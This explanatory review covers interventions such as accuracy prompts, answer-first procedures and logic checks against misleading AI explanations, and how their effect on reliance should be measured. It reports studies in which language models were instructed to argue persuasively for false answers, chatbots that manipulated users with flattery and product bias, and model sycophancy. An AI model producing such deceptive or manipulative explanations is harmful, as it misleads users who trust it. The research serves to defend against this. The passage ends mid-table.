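# Accuracy prompts and cognitive forcing against misleading AI explanations

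## What these interventions are and why they might work

AI chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, and when an answer is wrong, the reasons can make it easier to believe. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have therefore looked for ways to make people think before they accept what an AI system tells them. These interventions remind users about accuracy, ask for their own answer first, delay the AI's answer, or ask whether its argument is sound. They act on the user, who keeps the final decision, and leave the AI system unchanged. A designer can add them to a product without knowing in advance which answers will be wrong.

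One test item in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) was the false headline "Planned Parenthood announced 'Abort-a-Palooza' on April 2". GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, generated a case for each side. In the case for "true", it wrote that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, was launching a nationwide bus tour for a campaign named "Abortion Without Apology", with a stop in Raleigh. The honest explanation, which was shorter and duller, was that the organisation had said nothing about an Abort-a-Palooza. The named campaign and city make the false explanation look as if somebody had checked it. But even if the tour were real, it would not show that Planned Parenthood had announced an Abort-a-Palooza.

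### What counts as a misleading explanation

Research on AI uses the word "explanation" in two senses. In explainable AI, an explanation should show how a model arrived at its output. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses the everyday sense, in which an explanation is the supporting details that come with an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. The everyday sense is the relevant one for chatbots, because a chatbot's reasons are an argument for its answer, and readers should not treat them as a record of the computation behind it. Chatbots also give these reasons unasked, which Kim and colleagues think probably comes from training on human preferences, since people tend to favour longer and more detailed replies.

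A misleading explanation, then, is a set of reasons from an AI system that supports a false answer. Often nobody intends it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, the published version of the same study, mention a language model that received all the symptoms of an aneurysm and confidently put them down to a hangover. They also point to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to tell users what they already believe. In other cases a person wants the falsehood, and has the model argue for it. A deceptive explanation is a misleading explanation that somebody produces on purpose, and in experiments that somebody is usually the researcher. (Danry and colleagues use "deceptive" more loosely, for any explanation that defends a false claim or attacks a true one.)

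Deliberately deceptive explanations and ordinary errors may look much the same to the user, but the distinction matters for interpreting the evidence. Danry and colleagues wanted to test deceptive explanations at their best, so they generated several per headline and kept those that ranked highest on relevance to the headline and lack of repetition. Ordinary errors are less polished. Kim and colleagues took their explanations from ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, and three of the twelve for wrong answers contained contradictory statements. So the explanation itself sometimes contains a sign of the error, though most in that small set had no such contradiction.

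An explanation can fail to support its conclusion whether or not anyone intended to mislead. Danry and colleagues describe a user who asks an AI assistant about a headline blaming the climate crisis on vaccine production. The assistant replies that vaccine makers use lyophilisation and chromatography, and that these processes release greenhouse gases. Vaccine makers do use both, but there is no evidence that either contributes significantly to emissions. An explanation can thus contain true facts that are irrelevant to the answer, or that support it only when combined with a false claim. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the truth of the AI's verdict, and logically invalid if the verdict could still be false. Every statement in an invalid explanation may be true, but a valid explanation for a false answer must contain at least one false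 statement, which the user has to find.

### Fast and slow thinking

Most of the interventions rest on dual-process theory, a psychological theory that people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and automatic, and relies on rules of thumb. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it sparingly because it takes effort. Researchers who apply the theory warn against treating fast thinking as the problem and slow thinking as the cure. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) note in *To Trust or to Think* that quick pattern-matching is a large part of expertise. Quick judgment is often right, and for a user whose AI system is nearly always right, quick acceptance may be a reasonable policy. An intervention that slows people down on every question also slows them down on questions they would have handled well without it.

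Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely check each explanation for faulty reasoning, which is what the designers of explainable AI hoped they would do. Instead, they think, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and apply it to everything, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, go further and treat AI as a "System 3", a kind of thinking that happens outside the brain. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides the user's intuition as well as their deliberation. Their evidence comes from three experiments with more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). It isn't clear that describing this requires a third system, but the point about intuition matters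 for design. If the AI's answer overrides a user's first feeling that a headline is absurd, it might be worth asking for that feeling before the AI answers.

### From the emergency room and the news feed

Cognitive forcing began in medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that thinking errors lie behind most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors could learn to interrupt them. They would do this by deliberately applying rules, some general and some tied to a specific known pitfall.

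A decade later, *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) collected the devices then in use, which vary widely in force. At one extreme, a hospital removes concentrated potassium from its wards so that nobody can give it by mistake. At the other, doctors are merely encouraged to make the better choice. In between are checklists, a planned time-out in the operating room, and the rule that a doctor must exclude the worst possible diagnosis before settling on a milder one. Another device is looking for evidence against one's first impression. Some emergency physicians put off reading the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves, which is very similar to asking a user to answer before seeing the AI's answer.

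The medical evidence is weaker than this long list might suggest. Croskerry and colleagues could find no published examples of several of the devices, including the worst-case rule. The checklist result they cite, on catheter infections, involved getting staff to carry out five procedures they already knew were right, which is a different task from judging an argument. Training doctors to use forcing strategies has had mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes on written cases designed to test for them, but a similar course did not help medical students working through cases on a computer.

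Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing to AI-assisted decisions. They use the term for interventions that disrupt quick, rule-of-thumb reasoning at the moment of decision, unlike a course, which comes beforehand and depends on the person remembering it. Researchers disagree about how forceful an intervention must be to count. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for warnings that prompt the user to respond, and treat warnings that only prompt the user to reflect as milder. Anyone comparing results should check which kind of warning the participants saw.

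Accuracy prompts come from research on why people share false news. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) attributes this sharing to inattention. Most people dislike spreading falsehoods and can often recognise them, but while scrolling through a feed they are thinking about friends, jokes and politics and don't consider whether a post is true. On this account, a prompt reminds people that they value accuracy, without changing their values. It can be as small as asking them to rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline, or asking how important it is to share only accurate news.

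### Four interventions, four assumptions

Each kind of intervention is a bet on what goes wrong when a person accepts a bad answer. Applied to the Abort-a-Palooza headline, the bets look like this:

| Intervention | Example | Assumed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | A line above the chat asks how accurate the headline seems | Inattention: the user isn't thinking about truth |
| Answer-first procedure | The user rates the headline, then sees the AI's verdict and may revise | Anchoring: the AI's answer pulls the user's judgment towards it |
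| Delayed, hidden or partial answer | The verdict appears after 30 seconds, or only when the user clicks a button | Haste: the user accepts before thinking |
| Logic check | The user must say whether a bus tour would show that the headline is true | Unexamined reasoning: the user never tests the argument |

These categories overlap, and a product can combine them. Their assumptions are still worth examining separately, because even a sensible-looking intervention does little if the failure it targets doesn't occur.

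Inattention to accuracy plausibly explains why someone scrolling through a feed is misled. It is a less obvious explanation for someone who has just asked a chatbot "is this true?", because that person is already thinking about truth. An accuracy prompt might still help if the user stops paying attention to accuracy after getting a confident answer, or if they were doing something else, such as drafting a post, when the false claim came up.

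Anchoring means staying too close to the first opinion or number one sees. Committing to an answer beforehand gives users a position of their own, and Buçinca and colleagues expected that a disagreement would then make them curious about the AI's reasons. But when the AI's explanation is misleading, that curiosity draws users to it. In the study by Danry and colleagues, participants rated every headline before seeing any AI feedback, and the deceptive explanations still changed their minds. Because all participants gave a first rating, the study can't show whether the explanations would have swayed them more without it.

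A delay gives users time to think but doesn't prompt them to consider anything in particular, so they can spend a thirty-second wait thinking about something else. Hiding the answer behind a button may also keep users from dismissing good advice out of irritation. Buçinca and colleagues point to evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's first idea.

Of the four interventions, only a logic check directs the user to the content of the explanation. It suits the bus tour well, because anyone who looks for the gap between the tour and the headline can see it. It would help much less against an invented press release announcing the event. The headline would be true if the press release were genuine, so a user who checks only whether the conclusion follows will find nothing wrong. A logic check therefore has to ask about the premises too.

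All four also rely on the user being willing to do some thinking when asked. Psychologists measure part of this willingness as Need for Cognition, a stable personality trait that reflects how motivated a person is to think hard. People low in it are not necessarily less able. Buçinca and colleagues looked at it because they worried that forcing functions might help mainly those who needed help least, and in their experiment people high in Need for Cognition did benefit more on average. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of psychiatric judgments about violence risk in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in the trait. An average effect can therefore hide a group of users who get little from the intervention.

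### When the user doesn't know enough

None of these interventions fixes a fifth kind of failure, in which the user is attentive, unhurried and willing to examine the argument but lacks the knowledge to judge it. In the vaccine example, someone who has never heard of chromatography cannot work out how much gas it releases just by thinking about it.

Danry and colleagues' preprint mislabels one of its trivia statements, that the black box in a plane is black. It lists the statement as true, with an "honest" explanation about matte black paint and a "deceptive" one that says the box is bright orange so that it stands out after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, and the researchers missed the mistake even though they had set out to verify every item. Either explanation would settle the question if it were correct, but a reader can't tell which one is by thinking hard about the wording.

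Medical researchers disagree about how much human error comes from fast thinking. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that both fast and slow thinking produce diagnostic errors, and that the cause is a lack of access to the right knowledge. They reject the view that errors start in fast thinking and that slow thinking corrects them. An earlier review by Norman, Monteiro and colleagues found that teaching people to recognise biases did not reduce errors, but helping them reorganise what they knew had small but consistent benefits.

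Research on false news suggests that missing knowledge isn't the only problem, since people often share headlines they could have recognised as false. Inattention and missing knowledge probably both contribute. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, people who relied more on intuition were worse at telling true from false, and so were people with less basic scientific knowledge. In Pennycook and Rand's account, attention to accuracy helps only where people can readily tell that an item is false. Misleading explanations seem likely to make missing knowledge a bigger part of the problem, because they give users new premises that users can't check independently.

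Users may not notice that they are in this position. In the headline experiment, Danry and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better protected against deceptive explanations, and if anything believed false headlines more. Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, so this doesn't show that expertise is useless. But it suggests that asking users whether they feel able to judge an answer is a bad way to decide who needs help. Users in this position need information from outside the explanation. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI's response included links to sources, which users without background knowledge can use to check the answer.

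## How strongly misleading explanations persuade people

How much an intervention has to achieve depends on how far a misleading explanation moves people without one. The headline experiment by Danry and colleagues allows a fairly direct estimate, because some participants saw only a wrong verdict and others saw a wrong verdict with reasons.

### Wrong verdicts with and without reasons

In the experiment, 589 participants from the United States each judged 20 headlines. They rated a headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw the AI's feedback and could then revise the rating. The second slider started at their first rating, so anyone who did nothing left it unchanged. Danry and colleagues randomly assigned 289 participants to receive only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and 300 to receive a verdict with an explanation by GPT-3. About half of the feedback was deceptive,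 which participants learned only at the end.

Adding up the coefficients of the main regression gives these average ratings after the AI's feedback:

| Feedback from the AI | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict with honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

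Danry and colleagues report that a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and that a deceptive explanation added 0.32. The explanation actually added 0.25, because the regression measures the 0.32 relative to the effect of an honest explanation, which lowered belief in false headlines by 0.07. For true headlines, they give minus 1.72 and a further minus 0.72, and describe both as falls in belief. But both are interaction terms, which measure how much the effect on true headlines differed from the effect on false ones. Belief in true headlines actually fell by about 1.0 points with a wrong verdict alone and by another 0.25 with the deceptive explanation.

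All these figures come from comparing people who saw wrong verdicts with people who saw correct ones. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after a deceptive explanation than in participants' own first ratings.

The wrong verdict accounts for most of the effect. The reasons given for it raise ratings of false headlines and lower ratings of true ones by about a quarter of a point each on a five-point scale. This addition is small, but it was enough to reverse the ranking. People on average still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones after a wrong verdict alone, but they rated the false ones higher after a deceptive explanation.

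All this happened after participants had rated each headline themselves, but there was no comparison group to show whether rating first helped. The first rating committed them only lightly, because they placed a slider without giving reasons and were then invited to change it.

Deceptive explanations also moved ratings further than honest ones, by an extra 0.29 points on false headlines and 0.40 on true ones. This is the finding in the paper's title, but Danry and colleagues did not preregister the comparison, so they had not committed to it before seeing the data. They suggest that deceptive explanations, like false news, may be more novel and more emotional. The difference may also come from where people's ratings started. If most people already lean the right way on a headline, an honest explanation can move their ratings only a little further in that direction, while a deceptive one can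 move them across most of the scale.

### When the reasons matter

Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements, an experiment that Danry and colleagues report only in the appendix of the published paper. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points and lowered belief in true trivia by about 1.4. Adding an explanation did not significantly increase either effect. A plausible reason is that people know too little about a fact they have never thought about to question the verdict, so the verdict alone is enough to persuade them.

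Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with hard factual questions. They picked 12 questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Their 308 participants answered eight questions each with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Participants saw Theta's response before answering and weren't told afterwards who had been right. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 78.2% of participants agreed with it, compared with 82.8% when it included one.

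Explanations helped more when Theta was right, raising agreement from 67.2% to 78.2%. Averaged over right and wrong answers, they raised participants' accuracy by about three points. Removing explanations altogether would lose that gain, although the balance of benefit and harm would be different with other questions or a different error rate.

Explanations also made participants less likely to question wrong answers. Kim and colleagues let participants write a follow-up question if they weren't satisfied. After a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% wrote one, but only 28% did when the wrong answer came with an explanation. Explanations also raised participants' confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. An intervention that depends on users asking for more information would have to counteract this drop in follow-up questions.

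Reasons seem to matter more when someone would have to give up a firm belief. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people discussed questions with an adviser. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions for up to five minutes each and answered those five again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true.

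The third experiment, with 420 participants, ended with the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their confidence averaged 95%. The adviser argued for the wrong answer in a conversation with some people, while others saw a one-line hint that named that answer without giving reasons. The conversation changed 42% of answers and the hint changed 17%.

Explanations alone may not account for the whole gap, because in a conversation the model can also reply to objections and compliment the user. Still, although none of the three studies tested this directly, together they suggest that a verdict without an explanation will sway people who don't know the answer, while people who think they know it usually need an argument.

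### Assistants that are wrong every time

Jones and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of people who adopted its answer in that fifth conversation, from the first three experiments:

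| Participant's own answer | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people were no more careful with an adviser that had given four wrong answers (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). With feedback, they became more careful, but 61% of those who were unsure still followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. They had noticed the failures, since in the survey afterwards they rated this adviser's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

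Participants without feedback sometimes recognised a bad argument. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. But people who had resisted its false arguments were no warier of the next one. Jones and colleagues think these participants may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

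The fourth experiment, with GPT-5 and adults recruited online, suggests that people trust the model from the start rather than waiting for it to prove itself. In the first conversation, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers with the same assignment persuaded 50%. After four good answers in a row, the model's success rate was 90%, which was not a significant increase.

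As in the headline experiment, all participants answered before meeting the adviser and were still persuaded, but there was no comparison group that gave no initial answer. The instructions also told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically about what it told them. A great deal of persuasion evidently remains despite a general warning at the start, but how much the warning prevents is unknown because everyone received it.

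The highest percentages in the table probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. The "unsure" questions were those each participant felt least confident about, and someone that unsure would switch about 40% of the time by guessing. Some experiments pay participants for correct answers, but Jones and colleagues did not, and most of their participants were students. Their model was also instructed to persuade, whereas a chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake has no instruction to defend it. None of this explains away the results for participants who were confident and correct, who would have switched about 3% of the time by guessing.

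### Who resists

If people accept misleading explanations because they don't stop to think, people who habitually think harder should resist them better. The evidence for this is mixed. In earlier research, people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, were better at telling false news from true. Danry and colleagues gave their participants three items from the test and found that scores made no significant difference to the effect of wrong verdicts, with or without explanations.

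This analysis was exploratory, and three puzzles are a crude measure, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Danry and colleagues suggest that people may defer to a system that looks like a fact-checker, or that the explanations may introduce new facts that people can't verify by reflection. Either possibility is a reason to doubt an intervention that only prompts people to think. However, the study didn't test what people do when prompted on screen to stop, which can differ from their usual habits.

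Jones and colleagues found that people who like thinking were less likely to be persuaded. Across their first three experiments, the chance of being persuaded fell by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in Need for Cognition. This result was borderline after correction for multiple comparisons, but the evidence for a corresponding effect on changes in confidence was stronger. The 4-point difference is small when the adviser persuades half or more of its audience.

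Believing that they knew the subject gave people little protection in either study. In the conversations, people who reported more expertise got more questions right at the start but were no harder to persuade. Danry and colleagues report greater belief in false headlines among people who rated their own knowledge highly, but this finding rests on another interaction term, with a coefficient of 0.18 for each standard deviation (p = 0.02). After a bare correct verdict, people who felt knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly less than others did, by 0.11 points. After a deceptive explanation, the coefficients add up to an advantage of only 0.05. The deceptive explanations removed most of the small advantage that feeling knowledgeable otherwise gave people, but didn't make them more gullible than others.

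People who trusted AI more moved further towards a wrong verdict. On false headlines, each additional standard deviation of trust went with a further shift of more than a third of a point. Trust made no detectable difference to the explanation's additional effect. Participants rated their trust after the task, though, so the ratings may partly reflect how convincing they had just found the AI.

### Flaws that people notice

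Misleading explanations can be less persuasive when they are logically invalid, as in the bus tour example. Danry and colleagues found that, on false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations persuaded less than valid ones, with a coefficient of minus 0.35 (p = 0.02). The invalid explanations left belief at roughly the same level as a wrong verdict with no explanation. On true headlines, the study found no significant effect of validity.

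The researchers infer that people need a logical argument before they will believe something false, while almost any argument can make them doubt something true. The evidence for this is thin. The effect of logical validity on false headlines did not differ significantly from its effect on true ones (p = 0.13), so the study does not establish that validity matters only for false headlines. Each headline also had just one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines, and some other difference between those headlines could be responsible for the effect. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the researchers describe an analysis of people who saw explanations, but the regression table includes all 11,780 ratings.

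*Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), MIT Media Lab's plain-language summary of the study, presents this result as a reason to teach people logical thinking. That might work, but nobody in the experiment received any teaching or any prompt to examine the logic, including the participants who resisted invalid explanations.

Contradictions are easier to see than gaps in logic, and people were somewhat less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contained one. On the Brazil question, Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. Kim and colleagues found that 69.7% of participants agreed with wrong answers whose explanations contained such contradictions, compared with 83.3%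 when the explanation was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference. The high rate of agreement is more striking than the difference, because these explanations contained the evidence against the answers.

Participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers 68.2% of the time when it gave links to sources but no explanation, ten percentage points less than when it gave the answer alone. When it gave both links and an explanation, they agreed 76.9% of the time, so most of the benefit of links disappeared. Kim and colleagues also recorded clicks and found that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong and had supplied links, people who opened at least one got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Careful people may be more likely to click, which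 could explain part of that gap.

A flaw in an argument also protects listeners only if they know enough to see it. Across their combined experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true and false arguments were about equally persuasive to people who were 50% confident in their first answer. At 90% confidence, true arguments were more persuasive by about 17 percentage points. People with right answers were harder to talk out of them when they were confident. But confidence was a poor sign of being right on these deliberately tricky questions, where 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

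### An experiment where accuracy hardly changed

In one experiment, by contrast, the persuasiveness of explanations made almost no difference to accuracy. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make predictions from a short table of facts. Some judged whether a student would pass a course, given details such as study time and absences, and others whether a person's income was above a threshold. GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case and was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while three others also saw a prose explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

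Participants who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. Persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect, while extreme ones, which used exaggerated language, seemed to put people off and made them slower. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

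Overreliance can grow while accuracy stays level. Suppose an AI system is right in 70 cases out of 100, and explanations raise agreement by 3 percentage points when it is right and by 7 points when it is wrong. Users gain 2.1 correct answers in the first group of cases and lose 2.1 in the second, so their accuracy doesn't change even though they accept more of the AI's mistakes. The headline experiment can reveal this kind of harm because it reports results separately for correct and wrong verdicts.

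The baseline also makes the small difference in the prediction task less surprising. Marusich and colleagues compared explanations with a bare prediction, and had no group that worked without AI. A verdict alone already influences people strongly, so this comparison leaves out most of the AI's effect. Measured the same way, explanations added only a quarter of a point in the headline experiment and 4.6 percentage points of agreement with Theta's wrong answers.

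The tasks also differed in how easily an explanation could mislead. In the prediction task, explanations mostly interpreted facts that participants could already see in the table. The explanation for the Abort-a-Palooza headline introduced a bus tour that readers couldn't check on the screen. GPT-4o was also explaining its own predictions, while the models in the headline and adviser experiments were told to argue for false answers.

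Finally, participants in the prediction task learned after every case whether they had been right. In the adviser experiments, people became more careful with a bad adviser only when they got this kind of feedback. Chatbot users often don't get it, or get it weeks later, because they tend to ask about things they don't already know. Their situation is closer to that of the participants who followed an adviser 89% of the time after it had been wrong in all four previous conversations.

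## How to measure whether an intervention works

People readily follow wrong advice from an AI. Measuring only whether an intervention reduces this is not enough, because a user who rejected all of the AI's advice would get a perfect score.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice while it secretly steered them towards a harmful goal. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM labelled the manipulative replies and explained the tactics. Those participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than other participants' did. This is a large effect, but everyone talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the result would have looked the same if the labels had simply taught people to distrust chatbots.

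### Counting good and bad advice separately

A better test includes good advice as well as bad, and counts what people do with each. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, set out a way of doing this. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Bo and colleagues keep only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice, because only then does the participant have to choose between the two. They then calculate three numbers:

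- **Relative LLM reliance** is the share of helpful advice that people followed.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of bad advice that people resisted.
- **The appropriate reliance ratio** is relative LLM reliance divided by the share of bad advice that people followed, which is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, as they would if they chose at random which advice to follow. "Bad" advice includes advice that doesn't help. Someone who swaps one wrong multiple-choice option for another on the AI's advice has overrelied, even though their score is no worse.

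For numerical answers, Bo and colleagues use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved from their first guess towards the AI's number, divided by the full distance between the two. A person who guesses 600 jellybeans, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of 0.5. Researchers must then decide how much movement counts as reliance. In their bean-counting task, 79.7% of answers counted as reliance if any movement was enough, but only 32.7% did if people had to move almost all the way to the AI's number.

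In an invented example, an AI system gives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, and every answer contradicts what users first thought. A designer then adds a warning.

| Measure | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers followed | 70 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| Wrong answers followed | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Relative LLM reliance | 0.70 | 0.56 |
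| Relative self-reliance | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| d′ (ability to tell good advice from bad) | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| c (general reluctance to follow advice) | −0.26 | 0.05 |

Overreliance has fallen by a fifth, which the designer could report as a success, but users also follow a fifth less of the good advice. The ratio of good to bad advice they follow is therefore unchanged, and they get 116 of 200 answers right, down from 120.

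### Telling caution from better judgment

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI advice. Suppose each AI answer seems more or less right to the user. Correct answers seem more right on average, but some wrong answers seem more right than some correct ones. The user accepts any answer that seems right enough to pass a personal threshold.

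The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the average impression of correct answers and that of wrong ones, in standard deviations. At zero, the user can't tell them apart at all. The measure c describes the threshold. It is negative for someone inclined to accept advice and positive for someone inclined to reject it. If H is the share of correct answers that people follow and F is the share of wrong ones, then:

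d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for a share of 0.5 and about 0.52 for 0.7, so d′ before the warning is 0.52 − 0 = 0.52. After the warning, d′ is 0.15 − (−0.25) = 0.40.

To see why d′ fell, suppose that the warning had only made users stricter and left their judgment alone. By the time they were following 40 of the wrong answers, they would still have been following about 61 of the correct ones. They actually followed 56, so they gave up more good advice than caution alone would explain. (With only 100 answers of each kind, a difference this small could easily be chance.)

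The ratio doesn't capture this because it stays the same when both shares fall by the same proportion. It can also rise when judgment hasn't improved. If users became much stricter and followed 30% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, the ratio would jump to 2.0 while d′ stayed at about 0.51. So the ratio tends to overstate the benefit of interventions that make people reject most advice. But d′ assumes that both sets of impressions form bell curves of equal width, which nobody can check from two percentages. Researchers should report the two raw shares whichever summary they prefer.

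*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction in terms of payoffs. It separately measures what people lose by relying on the AI too much or too little overall and what they lose by failing to see when it is better than they are. This matters when choosing an intervention because a general warning may fix the first problem but probably won't fix the second.

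An intervention's effect also depends on how readily people take the AI's advice to begin with. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets from tasks including medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Unlike the participants in the adviser experiments by Jones and colleagues, these people were too reluctant to take advice, so a warning that made them more cautious would probably have made them less accurate.

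### How a study can give the wrong impression

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual reason for dropping cases in which the person already agreed with the AI, which is that these cases don't clearly show reliance. That is fair, but dropping them can hide a harmful rise in confidence. Someone who half believes the Abort-a-Palooza headline, and then reads about the bus tour, may become certain of it without changing their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used measures that miss this harm. A study can detect it by also reporting confidence and final accuracy across all the questions.

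**A study can make the AI wrong too often.** Bo and colleagues gave good and bad advice equally often to see how people react to both. This is efficient, but participants who notice frequent errors may become warier than they would be with a real product. The design also makes interventions look more useful than they are. Suppose the AI in the invented example were right in 900 of 1,000 disagreements. The warning would stop users from following 10 wrong answers and 126 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does far more damage than missing a correct one.

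A designer needs to know whether people do better with the AI and the intervention than with neither, so the test needs a group without AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) had a model argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. It left out a group that didn't discuss the theory, because earlier work had found almost no change in belief among people who talked to the AI about something else. This was reasonable for comparing the two sides of an argument, but it wouldn't be enough for a designer testing an intervention. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe a medical study in which members of the public who had help from leading models identified conditions no better than people using their ordinary resources. The models did better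 on their own, so without the comparison group the AI might have seemed helpful.

Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed make everyone answer before seeing the AI's answer, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge can itself count as cognitive forcing. Researchers can avoid this by including a group without AI, and Berger and colleagues show how to estimate acceptance from that comparison. Suppose the AI calls a headline true, and 60% of people without AI call it false. If only 36% of those who see the AI's answer call it false, the share has fallen by 24 of a possible 60 percentage points, so estimated acceptance is 40%. Berger and colleagues set negative results to zero, but a test of interventions should keep them, since they may mean that a warning made people less likely to give the AI's answer than if they had never seen it.

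**Measuring what people say about the AI.** In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 people saw honest explanations for correct answers and misleading ones for wrong answers, and they reported nearly the same trust in both. That is worrying, but reported trust doesn't always match behavior, since people sometimes follow advice they distrust and ignore advice they rate highly. Blanchard and colleagues mention a search experiment in which participants were more satisfied with an AI tool even when their decisions were less accurate.

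An intervention can change people's behaviour with little change in their awareness of manipulation, so a study that measures only awareness can miss the effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that barks when a chatbot uses a manipulative tactic. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used flattery, product bias and other tactics at set points. Without the dog, participants went along with 71.7% of the suggestions that came with a tactic, compared with 53.7% when the dog gave warnings they could dismiss. With these warnings, participants flagged hardly any more manipulative messages and didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards.

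An intervention tested only on accidental errors may not work against deliberate deception. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, some researchers planted false information in the AI's replies, while others used errors that models had made by themselves. An intervention that gets people to read more carefully could do well against accidental errors, which sometimes contain visible contradictions, but fail against more polished deceptive explanations. A warning about hidden motives could instead work against deception but fail against accidental errors, because it gives people no particular reason to doubt them.

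### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of these interventions would randomly assign people to five groups. Judging headlines is a convenient task because researchers can establish which are true and write a plausible case for either side.

| Group | What participants do |
|---|---|
| No AI | Judge each headline alone |
| No prompt | See the AI's verdict and explanation, then judge |
| Accuracy prompt | Answer a short question about accuracy, see the AI's verdict and explanation, then judge |
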